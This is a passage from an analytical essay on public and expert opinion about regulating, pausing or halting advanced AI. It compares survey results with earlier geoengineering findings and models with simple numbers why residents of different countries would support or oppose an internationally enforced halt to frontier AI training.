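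The survey has no question about harm to the respondent's country, so it can separate harm to oneself from harm to humanity, but not national harm from global harm, which is the contrast that mattered in 2015. Lundgren and Tallberg also analysed the beliefs one at a time, so each result could partly reflect another belief. Their data would allow a joint analysis of harm to oneself and harm to humanity, but not of national harm.

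The question about risk also puts opportunity and risk at opposite ends of one scale, so someone who expects AI both to cure diseases and to threaten human survival might choose the midpoint and be left out of the comparison.

The researchers randomly assigned the proposals but not people's beliefs, so people who see AI as risky may differ from others in many ways. For instance, they had less confidence in technology companies (a correlation of −0.37) and in their own government (−0.26). Distrust may be one reason pessimists oppose SRM, but here the more distrustful group had the stronger preference for safety. This would make sense if safety rules require less trust than SRM, since a badly run safety agency might achieve little, while a badly run SRM programme could disrupt a whole region's rainfall.

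Before the comparisons, respondents also rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation", giving an average of 5.3 out of 7. With country, background and other attitudes held constant, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. People who saw it as neither scored 0.21 points lower than that second group, perhaps because they did not care much about AI. Differences by social background were about as large as the difference by perceived risk. The most educated respondents scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated, and those on high incomes scored 0.62 points higher than those on low incomes.

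### Differences between countries

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents would choose a proposal. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| Germany | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 3 | 0* |
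| South Africa | 14 | −3* | 7 |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| India | 3* | 2* | 5 |
| China | 1* | 10 | −4 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that Indians prefer safety, but acknowledge in their supplement that the estimate falls just short of significance. Relatively few people with little education took part in India, so the weighting counted some respondents up to 17 times as heavily as the average, which makes the estimate imprecise. Without the weights, the preference for safety is significant in both India and China, so it probably exists in both but is weak.

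Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, but respondents there showed almost no preference for safety over innovation. They were also the most optimistic about AI. Many of them may want regulation that helps the technology develop, so support for "regulation" does not always mean support for restraint. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India place more value on growth driven by technology. In the simple model, they may expect to lose more from slowing AI down, but the survey did not measure this.

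Respondents in five countries preferred international regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the Chinese and American results to the two countries' position as the leading AI powers. If they are right, the pattern resembles the talks in Nairobi, where the major powers wanted to keep their freedom to act on SRM. But two countries are too few to establish this explanation, and China and the United States differ from the other five in many other ways.

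The American average may also hide a partisan disagreement. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently, and they split almost evenly. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that ideology made little difference across their seven countries, but their measure of ideology covered views on inequality, ownership and welfare, which need not match party loyalty in the United States.

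### Elites and experts

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. This definition of elite is much broader than the negotiators and officials in the SRM surveys, and most of the people it covers probably have no influence on AI policy. The elite respondents' preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than the other group's, and their preference for governments over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

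The comparison may partly reflect where the elite respondents live. About 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese sample had high incomes by national standards, compared with about 13% in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group therefore probably includes many people from India and China, the two countries with the weakest preference for safety, and Lundgren and Tallberg do not mention adjusting for this. They also did not plan the analysis in advance, so the result is tentative.

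Other comparisons have had similar results. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared AI researchers with the American public on how governments should treat AI systems that have experiences of their own.

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with an outright ban | 66% | 41% |
| Wanted immediate regulation | 41% | 66% |
| Thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

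The researchers expected less danger and wanted fewer restrictions. This is consistent with weighing costs against benefits, but people who build AI for a living also have a professional reason to oppose bans. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites another study in which American voters considered large-scale risks to society more likely and more serious than AI experts did, although both groups favoured regulation.

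### Harm to oneself, the country and humanity

Two American polls asked about AI's effects on society and on the respondent personally. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2 and asked whether these effects would be positive or negative. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which asked whether AI was good or bad for each.

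| | For society | For the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: negative | 46% | 28% |
| YouGov: positive | 31% | 31% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: bad | 57% | 49% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos: good | 42% | 50% |

In both polls, people were more pessimistic about society than about themselves. The gap was 18 points in YouGov's poll and 8 in the other, but much of the difference comes from the answer options. YouGov's respondents could say "neither" or "not sure", and 40% did so about their own lives. Among those who gave a definite answer, 60% were negative about society and 47% about their own lives, which is close to the other poll.

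Neither poll asked the general question about the United States as a whole, as distinct from society. The closest questions are those about jobs in YouGov's survey, in which 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among those in work, 41% expected fewer jobs in their own industry, and 36% were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. People again seem to expect less harm to themselves and their industry than to the country, though the 36% figure measures concern rather than expectation.

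Data centres are an exception to this pattern. About two thirds of respondents in the ABC poll opposed building new ones in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities. But people object to living near a data centre as much as to the technology, and their opposition is little evidence of how they would respond to a catastrophe.

The share of people who fear for humanity's survival varies with how polls word the question. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably be concerned without calling the risk high.

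Support for regulation is widespread. In YouGov's survey, 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. In its September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults surveyed by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

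Because agreement is this broad, expected harm can explain only small differences in support. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society, and 40% and 24%, respectively, saw a high risk of extinction. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. The parties were therefore 16 points apart on both measures of harm but only 5 points apart on regulation.

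The Rutgers researchers also found that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict rules. Similarly, perceived risk and support for regulation were only weakly correlated (0.11) in the seven-country survey. Many people who are optimistic about AI apparently consider rules a normal precaution, as they might for cars or medicines.

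### Pausing or banning advanced AI

Perceived risk also predicts support for stronger measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Trust in the government also predicted more support for such restrictions, while trust in AI companies or in the technology predicted less.

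Bullock and colleagues' result on trust in government resembles the 2015 finding that experts with more confidence in national pledges were more supportive of SRM. In both cases, people were more willing to back a measure if they trusted the institutions responsible for it. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for AI regulation in general. Trust may matter more for more drastic measures, or the results may differ because the studies differed in countries, dates and questions.

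In polls, support for a pause or ban on AI depends heavily on the alternative offered. For its report *The AI Safety Majority*, the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI policy, asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, to choose between pairs of policies. They preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%.

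Polls that ask about a pause by itself may likewise measure a general wish for action. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 American adults conducted from July 30 to August 4, 2025. Respondents read that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Of the respondents, 67% supported the idea, 16% opposed it, and 17% were unsure. The question did not mention any downsides or whether other countries would pause too. Crediting the proposal to experts and calling it temporary may also have raised support.

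The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found similar support among American adults. In its survey, 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Because the pause would end once safety was proven, respondents who expected proof soon could easily agree to it, while any who thought proof was impossible would have been agreeing to a permanent ban.

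Two reports from autumn 2026 suggest that support for regulating AI remained high. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026), from a progressive news site, describes a September poll on a bill that combined a pause with a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building such systems. Opposing a product is a weaker position than wanting the government to forbid it, and neither figure shows what trade-offs voters would accept.

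Competition with China could reduce support for a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it, but also want the United States to develop it faster than China. It would be hard to do both unless China also slowed down. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development "to manage potential risks to the U.S." over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question is unusual in naming risks to the country, but it did not measure how large respondents thought those risks were.

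### Why regulation is a different kind of test

In the simple model, people who are more pessimistic about the world are less supportive of an intervention only if they also expect it to have much worse side effects. Safety tests or reporting rules for AI companies may be expensive, but they carry no large dangers of their own, and there is little reason to think they would do more harm if AI were more dangerous. The model therefore predicts that people who fear AI more will want more regulation, which is what the surveys show.

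A powerful AI safety measure is one that would substantially cut the risk of an AI catastrophe but would itself be costly or dangerous. One example is an enforced halt to training the most advanced systems. Enforcing it might require governments to monitor one another's computing facilities, and perhaps to threaten states that refused. People who expect the worst from AI might also expect the worst from such a confrontation, in which case the 2015 pattern could reappear. Polls on a pause come closest to testing this, but respondents who aren't told about enforcement can easily imagine a pause with no dangers.

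No published survey appears to have tested both expected harm to the respondent's country and expected harm to the world as predictors of support for a measure of this kind. Bullock and colleagues link perceived risk to support for a ban, but their main findings do not compare national and global harm. Lundgren and Tallberg distinguish harm to the respondent from harm to human society but do not measure harm to the respondent's country. Almost all the other polls come from the United States, a leading developer of AI, so they provide little evidence about people in countries that would have to live with other countries' decisions to build AI systems or halt their development.

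An experiment like the one proposed for SRM could fill this gap by replacing climate damage with harm from AI. All participants would judge the same halt to AI training, with the same means of enforcement and the same stated risk of conflict.

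## What the geoengineering findings suggest for powerful AI safety measures

Some measures against an AI catastrophe would themselves be dangerous. Governments could, for example, enforce a halt to training the most advanced systems, monitor computing power internationally, and punish states that broke the rules. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, combine all three in a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until somebody knows how to build it safely.

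### The measures and their costs

The draft treaty limits the total computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover some models already behind the frontier. People could keep using existing AI.

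| Measure | How it would work | Danger or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt to frontier training | A ban on large training runs and on research that advances towards superintelligence | Lost benefits of better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, loss of the US lead |
| Internationally monitored limits on computing power | Governments locate AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them | Leaks of sensitive information, new powers for authoritarian governments |
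| Sanctions against violators | Economic sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden project | Retaliation and, at worst, war |

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the harms in the first two rows, but they think the race to superintelligence is more dangerous than the treaty and carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. The risk of war is harder to dismiss, because a state could treat the disruption of its AI project as an attack.

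The monitoring would reach far beyond the big AI companies. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Verifying compliance with the limits on research would require interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that countries would not trust one another to police their own compliance with an agreement.

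### Differences from SRM

Climate damage varies by country, so two people can expect the same global damage but very different damage at home. Human extinction would affect every country equally. For someone who fears only extinction, expected damage at home and expected global damage are therefore the same, and the contrast between them that divided climate experts in 2015 disappears.

Other harms would still differ between countries. AI could destroy more jobs in some than in others, and some are less able to defend themselves against criminals or terrorists who misuse AI. A halt would also affect each country's military position and impose economic costs mainly on countries with leading AI companies.

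One capable state could cool the planet against the wishes of all the others, but it could not halt AI development alone, because any other capable state could defeat the halt by continuing to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The closest equivalent to a free driver is therefore the state that develops AI fastest, since everyone else has to live with the risk it takes.

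A halt would be more like SRM if the United States and China agreed on one and imposed it on all other countries. The draft treaty's Executive Council would initially have only these two members, although others could join later. Many governments would then be subject to a programme they had not designed, as African states feared with SRM.

Just as a sudden end to SRM would cause rapid warming, the collapse of an AI halt might let developers advance much faster than before, because they would have more computing power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries that can monitor each other and respond to cheating. As computing power grows, a country that secretly resumes development needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so its rival has less time to respond. The pause can last only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than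 either country gains from cooperating. In one numerical example, this condition holds for 18.9 months.

The exact figure depends on Gan's assumptions, but any agreement that lets computing power grow has this problem. Limits on chip production could slow the process, but dangerous capabilities would still require less computing power over time. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this a threat to every such agreement. As the requirement falls, more actors can break the rules, until enforcement no longer works. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research partly for this reason.

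### The model with a shared catastrophe

In the simple model, a person supports an intervention if its benefit, (1 − m)·e·(wL·DL + wG·DG), is greater than the harm it causes, wL·SL + wG·SG. For a halt to frontier training, m is the chance that technical safety work and companies' voluntary commitments prevent the disaster. Because extinction can't be partly prevented, e is now the share of the remaining risk that the halt removes.

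Suppose everyone expects the same damage at home and worldwide, with DL = DG = 8. The other values are the same as in the SRM example (wL = 0.7, wG = 0.3, m = 0.4 and e = 0.5), and the numbers are again invented.

| | Country with leading AI companies | Country without them |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects at home (SL) | 4 | 1 |
| Side effects worldwide (SG) | 2 | 2 |
| Benefit | 0.6 × 0.5 × (5.6 + 2.4) = 2.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 × (5.6 + 2.4) = 2.4 |
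| Cost | 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4 | 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 |
| Position on the halt | Opposes | Supports |

The two residents agree completely about the danger of AI and disagree about the halt only because one of them would lose more from it. In the SRM example, the losses from the intervention were equal, and the disagreement came from differences in expected climate damage.

The resident of the leading country would support the halt if expected damage rose above 11.3 or the alternative's chance of success fell below 15%. The other resident would still support it unless expected damage fell below 4.3 or the alternative's chance of success rose above about two thirds. Someone in either country who cared equally about all of humanity would support the halt, because the benefit of 2.4 exceeds the loss of 2.0. A resident of the leading country who gave their own country more than a fifth of the total weight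 would oppose it.

Pausing might set a leading country back less than it seems. In Gan's model, the follower learns partly from the leader and has less to learn as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

For a poorer country, though, an SL of 1 may be too low. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) cites a World Bank report in which AI could let developing countries make a hundred years of progress in ten if they soon fix shortages of electricity, internet access and skills. It also cites a much lower International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade. If the second resident expected to lose enough of this growth to raise SL above about 2.6, both residents would oppose the halt. However, much of the growth might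 come from existing AI, which the draft treaty would leave in use.

Job losses and misuse would again make damage differ from place to place. Suppose that extinction accounts for 6 of the 8 units and that other local harms range from 0 to 4. DL then ranges from 6 to 10, and the benefit of the halt ranges from about 2.0 to 2.8. Neither resident would change sides, because the gap in cost is larger than the gap in benefit in this example.

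An AI version of the 2015 comparison would have to ask about harms that can differ between countries, such as unemployment or cyberattacks. If it asked only about extinction, respondents would give the same answer for their own country as for the world, so the survey couldn't measure the two effects separately. It could show whether pessimists support a halt, but not whether they do so out of concern for their own country or for the world.

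People who think AI is more dangerous might still oppose a halt, because they may expect it to last longer and need harsher enforcement, just as climate pessimists may expect a larger SRM programme. Suppose a resident of the country without AI companies raises their estimate of the damage from AI from 8 to 12, and expects the halt to have 0.6 units of extra side effects, both at home and worldwide, for each extra unit of damage. The halt's expected benefit rises to 3.6, but the expected harm from its side effects rises to 3.7, so this resident now narrowly opposes it.

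### Doubts about the alternative

Someone who loses faith in technical safety work and voluntary commitments has more reason to want a halt. In the example, the benefit of a halt rises by 0.4 if m falls from 0.4 to 0.3. But the same person may also lose faith in the institutions that would run the halt, and support falls if this doubt raises the expected cost by more than 0.4. That is a 12% increase in the leading country and a 31% increase in the other, so doubt can more easily reduce support where the expected cost is already high.

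The result probably depends on whom people distrust. Governments are responsible for both climate pledges and any SRM programme. On AI, companies make voluntary commitments but governments would enforce a halt, so a person can distrust companies and still have some confidence in governments. Bullock and colleagues' American survey fits this, since trust in AI companies and trust in government were linked to support for restrictions in opposite directions. However, Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link across seven countries between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation in general.

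Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has both kinds of doubt, about companies and about rival governments. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single careless company could endanger the public, so he wants binding rules. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

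Amodei also has more confidence in the alternative than supporters of a halt do. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. These disagreements are largely about m, and as the simple model predicts, the least confident people are the most willing to stop.

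A halt could also make the alternative more likely to succeed. Like many supporters of SAI, people who want to slow AI hope to gain time. In his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

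To include this in the model, let g be the amount by which a halt raises the chance that safety work succeeds. The benefit becomes [(1 − m)·e + g·(1 − e)]·(wL·DL + wG·DG). In the leading country, the benefit would exceed the cost only if g were above 0.25, so the halt would have to raise the chance of success from 40% to more than 65%. Amodei's argument is therefore easier to accept for a low-cost delay than for a high-cost halt.

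### Do beliefs about AI risk move together?

Heninger wondered whether people who work on AI safety have a general factor of doom, like the one he suspected among climate experts. He listed nine questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can:

- How soon will someone develop it?
- How abruptly will AI advance after that?
- Would a small error in an AI's values be disastrous, or are similar ethical systems about equally good?
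- How hard is it to teach values to an AI?
- How hard is it to build an AGI that accepts correction?
- Will minor failures give warning of catastrophic ones?
- How likely is extinction if nobody solves these problems?
- How hard is it to design good governance for AI research?
- How hard is it to put that governance into practice and enforce it?

If each question had only a gloomy and a hopeful answer, there would be 512 possible combinations. Heninger had the impression that many people's answers are correlated, though he admitted he had no good evidence. Some correlations would be reasonable. For example, someone who thinks it is hard to teach an AI values may think it is hard to make one accept correction for the same technical reasons. Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive have much less in common with beliefs about enforcement.

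Heninger made a rough check using AI Impacts' survey of machine-learning researchers. He compared three pairs of answers and saw no correlation. This is weak evidence against a general factor among safety researchers, because they were not the people surveyed and because all three comparisons involved the date when human-level AI might arrive, while none involved governance. He proposed a proper survey of safety researchers, but no published study appears to have asked them all nine questions.

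A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reports that many AI experts know little about the main concepts of AI safety, and that those who know least are the least concerned about a catastrophe. Knowledge of the field may therefore affect many answers at once, which would make them correlated even if nobody answers from a general mood. But the concern could also come first, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

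The last two questions matter most for a halt. Someone who is pessimistic only on the first seven has a strong reason to support one, but someone who is also pessimistic on the last two may expect it to fail. In the example, if damage rises from 8 to 10 but the halt removes only 30% of the remaining risk instead of 50%, the benefit falls from 2.4 to 1.8. A general factor of doom could therefore make the most frightened people less supportive of a halt, and researchers who asked only about danger would not learn why.

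Heninger also suggested checking whether people who are pessimistic about one field are pessimistic about others. Two speeches at the UN in September 2026 illustrate how such a pattern might look. President Trump said the people who now warn about AI are the same ones who exaggerated global warming, while Secretary-General António Guterres described the climate crisis and AI as "chapters of the same story". But politics could produce this pattern just as well as temperament.

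### Positions on slowing AI in 2026

Public statements by executives and politicians can illustrate these arguments but cannot be used to test them, because the speakers have commercial and electoral reasons for what they say. Their proposals also differ, and as with SRM, a person can support preparing a measure without wanting to use it now.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate halt. One comment published with the letter warns that bad implementation can make things worse, so people can worry about both AI and the remedy. A slowdown could hurt the signatories' employers, which suggests that narrow self-interest does not explain their position. But employees who worry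 about AI were more likely to sign, so the letter does not establish what most of their colleagues think.

Two months later, Amodei proposed slowing development without stopping it. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their safety standards and pace, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that this could preserve the American lead. If it did, it would avoid much of the loss that makes the leading country in the example oppose a halt.

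Company leaders went further in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Jakub Pachocki proposed shared limits on developing more powerful models until researchers can better understand and monitor AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. On November 30, Amodei asked for laws letting the government block dangerous models, and for a 60-to-90-day wait before companies could use a much more capable model to build its successors. He prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities over the limits on computing power that Scher and colleagues propose.

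Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei calls that "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that its own pause in September hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. A company loses less ground under a rule that binds everyone than by stopping alone, so support for common limits does not show that it would accept a large loss. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose a slowdown.

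A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes much closer to an enforced halt. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules, Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in existential catastrophe. The bill has little chance in the current Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections. Chinese developers could continue under a purely national halt, which is the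 problem Scher and colleagues describe.

Trump still opposes an AI slowdown, which Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes to his view of AI as a contest with China that the United States must win. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he rejected "globalist regulation" and any attempt to "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the model's terms, he expects a halt to do great harm at home. But he has also called the risks of AI a "hoax", which implies a low D, and either belief would be enough to make him oppose a halt.

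Trump's government does accept measures that let the United States keep its lead. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" but gave no details. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The countries are also setting up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which is also compatible with continued development.

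Governments without leading AI companies have been more open to international limits, but with conditions. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and that Pakistan backed a slower pace but warned that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". In November, participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that they also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. None of these governments endorsed a halt in those statements. Their requests suggest that they see losing access to AI as a real harm, so a treaty that guaranteed them access might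 win more of their support than further warnings about extinction.
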